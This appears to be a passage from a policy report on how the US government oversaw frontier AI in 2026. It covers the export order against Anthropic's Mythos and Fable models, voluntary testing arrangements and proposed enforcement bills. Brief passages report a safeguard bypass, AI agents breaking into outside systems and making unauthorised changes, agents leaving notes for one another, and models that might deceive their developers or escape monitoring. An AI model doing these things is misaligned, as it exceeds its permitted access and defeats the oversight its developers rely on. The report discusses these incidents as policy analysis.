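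The order allowed American customers to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, Commerce used a control on foreigners to bring about a domestic shutdown that export law gives it no direct power to order.

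### Last resort or overreaction

The government made its case mostly through the press. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote publicly that a trusted partner had found the bypass, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in a review of the episode by the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute). Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

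Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow" flaw. It argued that a recall on those grounds was disproportionate, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new models from reaching customers. It wanted the process for blocking unsafe releases to be set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts", but did not deny that the government should have that power.

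Anthropic later tested other models on the reported vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and in its first statement it had described the findings as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities without mentioning exploit code. But outside experts also thought the report was modest. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the official response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

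The comparison with weaker models does not resolve the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government so that it could strengthen its own defences first. On that view, even a small gap in Fable's filters matters because the underlying model is much more dangerous, whereas a similar gap in Claude Haiku's would expose no dangerous abilities. Anthropic says this bypass exposed none of the dangerous abilities, and officials have published nothing that would show otherwise.

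Officials may have had another reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would fit the legal ground in the letter far better than Amazon's report does. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, and the government has not published any evidence for the suspicion.

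### Who decided, and what CAISI did

Commerce issued the order, but Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to the official who described the phone calls to Axios. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* portrays the decision as a contest to influence the President among Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less influential. Bessent's role is notable because he does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

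Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, was among the officials who gave their views. The published accounts do not describe any technical or licensing assessment by his staff before the order, so the episode is better evidence about the bureau's legal powers than about its judgement.

CAISI had apparently examined the model days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer calls CAISI's involvement peripheral and concludes that the agency's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

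CAISI became more involved once the models were offline. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials, and the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office joined the discussions. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic came to Washington hoping to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient and the company had to make more.

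Anthropic gives a more flattering account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The researchers could think that about the safeguards as a whole and still want one vulnerability fixed. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its results, but that same month the administration had stopped it from releasing model assessments.

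### How access came back

The initial talks had ended without agreement on next steps by Tuesday 16 June, Herrera and Nolan report. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown that the company had made "significant progress" and that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", though *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) does not record how. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for the organisations named in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the passage extending the exemption to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. *US allows partial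 release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access. Fable, the more heavily guarded version, remained under export control.

Clearing whole organisations avoided having to check each user's nationality. It also meant that a department applying export law was approving an American company's American customers.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July. Not all former Mythos users regained access. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign partners, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

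The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes what Anthropic agreed to in return, as Lutnick put it. The company would look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

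- early access for government testers, both to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to the safeguards around them;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

These promises go further than the export order, which concerned two models already on the market. Commerce gained a say in future releases less than a month after the President's executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway. But it made the promises while Commerce controlled its most valuable products, and the two sides negotiated them privately. The Atlantic Council complains that the next company has no guidance on what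 it would have to do.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal would score a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. Neither the industry nor the government had an agreed scale in June, so officials and Anthropic had no shared definition of a serious flaw when they argued about whether one was serious.

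### Reactions abroad

The shutdown affected allies who had no part in the dispute. Anthropic already barred users in China, so the people newly cut off included customers in friendly countries and foreign staff in the United States. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable. Nolan reports similar alarm in France, where former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call".

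These were individual politicians, not governments announcing policy. At the G7 summit in Évian that week, allied leaders called for global cooperation on safety standards. Amodei, who attended, urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter". The damage could matter to an agency that depends on export controls, because the controls work better when allies adopt them too, and an ally that fears losing access has a reason to build its own models or buy elsewhere.

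### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a customer rather than Anthropic itself, sued the government in Washington on 23 June in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that losing Fable caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, because a small company cannot catch up after falling behind in such a fast-moving market.

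Legion asked the court to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing control classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that Fable and its answers were protected "informational materials". The first argument was important because of the Act's exemption from ordinary court review.

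Legion dropped its claims after Commerce rescinded the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no judge ruled on them. A short-lived order like this is hard to test in court because the government can withdraw it before a judge rules and then use the same legal theory again.

### GPT-5.6 and later uses of the tool

OpenAI held back its next model without receiving any publicly known export order. On 26 June, the day the government partly eased the order on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called the arrangement a "short-term step". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The wider release was still on hold in early July while OpenAI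 held daily technical talks with officials, who later approved the release.

One person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now avoid crossing the White House. OpenAI's caution is consistent with that prediction, but the company might have accepted the request even if Anthropic had never received a letter. OpenAI had already previewed the model to officials, and it linked the delay to the voluntary testing process that the June executive order had set up.

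Commerce had not publicly issued a comparable order against another model by 4 December 2026. It could have issued one privately, since is-informed letters are confidential and a company might comply without announcing it. The closest later step was the November rule on remote access to advanced chips, which does not control online use of models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. As in June, the bureau supplied the legal authority, while other parts of the government appear to have made much of the policy.

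### A shutdown is not a licensing system

The order took both models offline within five hours of the letter, and no other federal body could have compelled this as quickly. It worked because Anthropic controlled the computers that held the weights and complied. The same letter would have done little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The order may not have made anyone safer, since according to Anthropic's evidence an attacker could have had the same help from other models throughout.

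Commerce never published a test that Fable had failed, a finding of harm, or a rule that another developer could follow. Anthropic learned what the government would accept by proposing fixes, some of which officials rejected. Lutnick then restored access by writing two letters that narrowed and then ended the requirement. As far as the public record shows, access did not return through BIS's ordinary process of granting a licence application.

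The case offers almost no evidence about how routine licensing would work. Resolving a dispute over one underlying model took 18 days and the attention of several cabinet-level officials. A regular system would have to handle many models from many companies, with deadlines, written reasons and some way to appeal. Career staff, who played little visible part in June, would make most of the decisions.

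## The case for voluntary standards and testing

One response to the June shutdown would be to replace improvised orders with a proper licensing system. Opponents of licensing want CAISI to test models and advise the government and developers on the results, while developers decide what to release and no agency has the power to approve or block a model.

The White House has endorsed much of this position in official documents, though it has not always followed it. Other supporters include Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. In May 2026 they proposed that developers agree to give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before its public release. The government would use that time to identify threats and prepare a response through its existing channels. Writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think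 tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) endorsed the idea in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* and pointed out that it needs no new law.

### The testing agreements

The Biden administration set up what is now CAISI after its 2023 executive order. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models. The testing continued under the Trump administration, which had been expected to turn CAISI towards speeding up AI development. CAISI also published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

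Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in early May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Commerce said it had renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the secretary's directives and the President's AI action plan. The agreements provide for joint research and for evaluations before and after release. CAISI can warn a developer about what it finds but has no legal power to delay a release.

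### The executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a separate review process on top of these agreements. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. Ball and Frazier had wanted a civilian testing centre to receive the models. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities.

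Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps them choose. An earlier draft of the executive order set the period at 90 days, and one unsigned version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

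The order's bar on licensing is narrow. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a source of licensing power, but they keep their powers under other laws. When Commerce demanded export licences from Anthropic ten days after the order, it relied on the Export Control Reform Act. The demand was hard to reconcile with the order's purpose, but it did not breach section 3(c).

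The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework for these reviews. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that they met the deadline after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials presented the framework to a larger group of companies at the White House. The companies present agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

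The White House has not published the framework, so its terms are known only through people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once developers have released them.
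- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, rather than a single office.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it.

Nolan takes the last point to refer to the developer's own staff, which would make it one of the few government limits on how a company uses an unreleased model internally. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. A late version gives testers a better idea of what customers will receive but leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem.

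A White House official told Axios that the administration will not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner wrote about it for the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) relies on companies to check themselves. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page document, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised controls to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team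 would check that the controls worked, and an outside auditor and a board committee would provide further scrutiny.

The signatories had no public timetable until 3 December, when they met administration officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold the first board reviews by the end of January.

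The auditors are therefore due to start a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for audit standards. NIST could write these without new power to punish companies. If the companies write them alone, they will choose the test their own auditors apply.

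| Arrangement | Who examines the model | When |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Before and after release |
| Framework under the June order | Officials from several agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
| September accord | The company's own team, an outside auditor and a board committee | During training and deployment |

### Speed and candour

Supporters of voluntary standards can argue that binding rules would soon be outdated. By the time an ordinary regulator has finished taking public comments, developers may have released a new generation of models. When BIS set a computing threshold for its 2025 rule on model weights, the agency already expected to have to raise it. CAISI can replace a test as soon as its researchers find that models have outgrown it, because no company's right to sell a product depends on the result.

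This is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes and regulations, but a weaker reason to do without enforcement. Congress could require developers to take whatever test CAISI currently uses, and CAISI could update the test without a change in the law. Enforcement agencies can also move quickly if Congress lets them, as BIS showed in June.

Companies may also share more with a testing body that cannot punish them. Suppose a developer discovers two weeks before a launch that its model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. It has more reason to tell CAISI if CAISI cannot cancel the launch. American aviation uses the same principle. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot fine them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can.

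The leading developers have given CAISI access since 2024 although no law requires it, which is some evidence that the approach works. But they had other reasons to cooperate, such as the government's classified knowledge of weapons and its value as a customer. The comparison with aviation also supports a strong regulator, because NASA's reporting system operates alongside an agency that can ground aircraft. Pilots are candid because the two bodies are separate. CAISI is less separate from enforcement, because the Commerce Secretary who signed the order against Anthropic oversees both CAISI and BIS. After June, a developer deciding what to show CAISI has to consider what else the secretary might do with the information.

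### The political use of a licence

Loesel's main objection to licensing is that a government that can block a product can demand almost anything in return for approval. The first condition might be reasonable, such as safeguards against helping users build cyberweapons. A later administration could ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel expects this to happen under any party, because each administration inherits the powers its predecessor created.

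Loesel's example is China, where the government began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative-AI services in 2023. He says officials designed registration as a light requirement, then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. The government now decides which AI products its citizens can use and what content they may produce.

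China is an imperfect guide to the United States, where courts can strike down conditions that violate free speech and Congress could list the only permissible grounds for refusing a licence. These protections would make it much harder to turn a safety review into a political one, though a company that needs approval quickly may give in rather than spend a year in court.

The Anthropic case is better evidence for Loesel's argument than China is. Anthropic made promises about future models while Commerce controlled two of its existing ones. But Commerce did this without an AI licensing law, so declining to pass one would not remove the danger. It might even make the danger worse if officials keep using broad powers that Congress wrote for other purposes and that have fewer limits than a well-drafted licensing law would.

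Several opponents of licensing have made a similar complaint about the administration's own system. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government's role in choosing trusted partners under the June order could invite "weaponization" against companies that have conflicts with it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, told Nolan that officials were building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that looked more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that even David Sacks, who had publicly faulted Anthropic earlier in June, later warned against restricting access to American models. He wrote that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

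### Punishing harm under existing law

Opponents of licensing can also argue that the law already punishes people who do harm with AI. Section 4 of the June order takes this approach. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, and cites existing federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Voluntary promises can also acquire legal force. A company that publicly claims to follow the September accord but does not may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against such deception.

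These laws work best against a person who deliberately misuses a model. If a criminal tells an AI agent to steal a hospital's records, prosecutors can charge him much as they would if he had written a program to do it. Prosecutors would have a harder time if a company's agents broke into another company's systems without being told to, because the main computer-crime statute generally requires intent or knowledge.

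Several such incidents occurred in 2026. Nolan recounts one in which a testing contractor's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model broke into an outside service and made unauthorised changes. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. The owners of the systems broken into can sue for their losses, which gives developers some reason to be careful. But a lawsuit can't undo the damage, and a developer may not be able to pay for a very large disaster.

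The same incidents expose a gap in voluntary review before release. Under the June framework, the government sees a model shortly before launch, but companies may have been running it internally for months. CAISI could agree with developers to test earlier versions if both sides had the time and staff.

### When a company declines

The executive order sets no penalty for a company that does not share its model. However, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq, suggests that participation could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

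Events later in June made that prediction more credible. Anthropic received the export order on the day officials say it refused to withdraw or fix Fable. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the White House's cyber and science offices, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Supporters of a voluntary system must choose whether officials should penalize companies that refuse to take part. If refusing carries no penalty, the developers most likely to stay out are those with something to hide or too little money to wait 30 days. If officials punish refusal through export controls or lost contracts, companies face a licensing system without published criteria, deadlines or an appeal. A system without penalties can still be useful because it covers the leading companies while they choose to cooperate, but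 it cannot guarantee that the next company to reach the frontier will do the same.

The framework also leaves some developers without a clear way to take part. It does not cover open models, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, and many companies with less advanced systems expect to be left out. Nolan found that companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, so even a voluntary test can affect competition.

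### When officials ignore the tests

Cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic in June. A source at the company told Axios that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had explicitly approved its deployment. The source had an obvious interest in saying this, and Amazon's researchers had found something new by the time Commerce acted. But if the account is accurate, a developer can comply fully with the voluntary system and still lose its product because senior officials change their minds.

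CAISI's evaluation did not cause the shutdown, so defenders of voluntary testing could blame the government's coercive power instead. Without its export-control power, the government would have had to persuade Anthropic. But that power exists, and none of the voluntary arrangements limits its use. CAISI's advice is of little use to a developer if another official can disregard it without giving a reason.

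Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the June halt to CAISI's public reports was meant to last while officials put the executive order into effect. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will learn neither the criteria for the new reviews nor the reasoning behind their outcomes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is on the other side of the licensing debate and favours enforceable federal rules, makes a similar complaint. The government has a strong case for keeping a test of hacking abilities secret, because a published test would help attackers and let developers train models to pass, but a weaker one for concealing who is eligible for review and what happens afterwards.

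### Putting CAISI into law

Congress could make CAISI's position more secure without letting it block models. CAISI exists by executive decision, so a president can rename, redirect or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bipartisan House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish it in statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

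The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's maximum for 2026. Obernolte thought this too little for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Even $100 million would only have been a spending limit, since Congress provides the money separately each year. The committee approved a companion bill that would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems.

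The Future of AI Innovation Act, sponsored in the Senate by Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards, guidance and performance benchmarks. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would set up testbeds, partly in the national laboratories, to measure what AI systems can and cannot do. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* also describes a prize competition, public datasets for AI research and a coalition with allies on standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but it never became law. Both current bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

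Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not oblige anyone to consider its advice. Congress could address that without giving CAISI power over developers. It could require officials to obtain CAISI's written assessment before they restrict a model, and to explain publicly if they depart from it. It could also require CAISI to publish its methods and findings, with secret details in a classified annex, and forbid it to pass companies' confidential material to enforcement agencies except in an emergency.

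A law of this kind would restrain officials much more than developers. Lutnick would have found it harder to issue the June order if he had needed to get a written technical assessment and justify ignoring it. CAISI would still have to rely on developers to hand over their models. Congress could encourage them by requiring federal agencies to buy AI services only from companies that submit to testing, but that would have little effect on a developer that doesn't want federal contracts.

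## The case for an enforcement office in the Commerce Department

A law that made CAISI permanent would leave developers free to ignore its findings. Some members of Congress want the Commerce Department to have a separate office that enforces binding rules. NIST would still measure what models can do and BIS would still license exports, while the new office supervised developers' conduct inside the United States. Since 2024 the idea has gone through four versions, which differ on whether the government should review models before release and whether officials or private auditors should examine them.

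### The 2024 bill

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which Senator Romney and his colleagues proposed that December, would have created an AI Safety Review Office with the power to block a model's release. The office would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would first have estimated what a person could do without the model, so that the test measured only the added danger. Developers would have run the test themselves and submitted the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough.

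BIS would help set reporting procedures and help decide what chip sellers and cloud companies must find out about their foreign customers, but it could not veto a model's release. NIST would help the office write mandatory standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. CISA would write the standards for protecting model weights from theft. Eight agencies, including BIS, NIST and the NSA, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

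A company whose model the office prohibited would receive an explanation and could ask for a second review. It could also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who had 90 days to decide. Unlike ECRA, which exempts BIS from ordinary court review, the bill did not exempt the office, so the company could presumably have sued as well. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model carried up to 10 years in prison, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

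The bill left two gaps in the office's power. It defined "deploying" a model as giving access to someone outside the company, so the office could not have stopped a developer from running a dangerous model internally. It also did not expressly require developers to wait for a review to finish before releasing a model, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

### The June draft and the July bill

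In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it a Commerce Department centre with a director appointed by the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The sponsors' *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) put CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million. The sponsors also proposed letting CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

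CAISI would have evaluated models and written security standards, but developers would not have had to follow the standards. The binding duties concerned disclosure. Large developers would have had to report serious safety incidents to the government. The draft also provided for government-licensed private auditors, called "independent verification organizations".

The sponsors took a different approach in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill gives the main regulatory powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties that increase with a developer's size:

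- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model it releases, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does so, and regularly report the catastrophic risks of its internal use of models. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years.
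- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, after public notice and comment. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this rulemaking power as narrow.

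The verification organisations would apply a broader test than compliance with the company's own framework. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Congress would therefore be leaving a private firm, at least at first, to estimate a model's value as well as its dangers. A model that greatly speeds up drug discovery could pass despite risks that would make a less useful model fail.

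*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary's position rests on one line in the bill's definitions. The bill authorises no general budget and does not mention CAISI, NIST or BIS. The Under Secretary could read auditors' reports and demand new assessments but would have no express right to test a model directly. The office could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power might fall entirely outside the law.

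Obernolte's other bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would keep the testing centre under the official who runs NIST, according to the substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026). If both bills passed, Commerce would have an enforcement office outside NIST as well as the testing centre within it. Supporters of a separate office want something close to this, but the FRONTIER Act would not require the enforcement office to use the testing centre's work.

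### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill reserves its strongest power for the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need her agreement. "Imminent catastrophic risk" covers a present risk of catastrophe as well as an impending one, so the Secretary would not have to show that a disaster was about to happen.

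Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March because a model seems able to escape its developer's control. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, must show the company the information behind the order, and bears the burden of justifying it. The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.

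A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings based on current facts. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations are punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. But until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the 18 days that Commerce kept Anthropic's models under export control in June. If it lapsed without a final order, no judge would rule on whether the Secretary had good reason to issue it.

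Even so, the company would have far more protection than Anthropic had. The FRONTIER Act would have required Lutnick to describe the danger, set conditions for lifting the order, and send Congress a copy within three days.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause might not have prevented the June order, because Lutnick cited a different risk, that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. Anthropic could have replied that the clause covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the model's hacking abilities were what worried officials. A court would have had to decide which motive mattered. Congress could avoid that argument by stating whether the government may still use export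 controls to restrict online access to an American model.

### Trahan's November revisions

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The office could order developers to correct problems, and violations would carry civil penalties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would set a federal minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force, and that Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

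Corrective orders would give officials an option between accepting a developer's promises and shutting down a model. Under the July version, if an auditor found that a company had stopped logging what its internal agents do, the company would have to respond within 14 days, and the auditor would then report whether the response was adequate. But no clause expressly requires the company to follow the auditor's recommendation, although the Under Secretary's rules would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". A corrective order would let the office make the company resume logging without claiming that a catastrophe was possible.

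Much depends on how the unpublished text settles what evidence the office needs for a corrective order, whether a developer must obey while it appeals, and whether the assistant secretary or the Commerce Secretary makes the final decision. Senate confirmation and a named office would at least correct an odd feature of the July bill, which gives a regulator wide duties but almost no institution to support her.

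The July version had stalled before then. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. H.R. 9925 will lapse on 3 January unless the outgoing Congress enacts it, but Trahan can introduce a new version in a House that her party controls.

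### Why Commerce, and why a new office

Supporters of a Commerce office can argue that it would build on the department's existing work and powers. CAISI's staff have tested frontier models since 2024, and CAISI has agreements with five leading developers. A regulator outside Commerce would have to build its own relationships with developers or rely on CAISI's. The commerce secretary also oversees BIS, which could act on the office's findings. For example, if the office learned that a foreign company was about to obtain stolen model weights, BIS could use its own powers against that company.

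This argument is stronger for some drafts than for others. The June draft would have moved CAISI's staff and agreements directly into the new structure, but that structure would have been only a voluntary body. The July bill created an enforcer but left CAISI's staff in NIST. The 2024 bill provided for staff on loan from eight agencies and authorised $50 million for the office, so its plan for the first year was more credible than the FRONTIER Act's.

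The legal argument is stronger because a statute written for AI, unlike export law, can regulate what an American company does with American staff in its own building, such as the hacking test in Texas that BIS could not stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to report the catastrophic risks of such internal use, normally every three months, and the Secretary could halt a test that met the emergency standard.

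The FRONTIER Act would also cover a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, or that escapes control without anyone abroad receiving it. It lists both as critical safety incidents. These dangers have little to do with where a customer lives, so a regulator whose powers depend on nationality is badly placed to deal with them.

The argument shows why Congress should write a new law, but not why Commerce should enforce it, since Congress could give identical powers to the Energy Department or a new agency. The case for Commerce is that it already has CAISI, and building an office around an existing team would be much quicker than starting from scratch. That advantage has to outweigh the department's duty to promote American trade.

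### Other ways to divide the work

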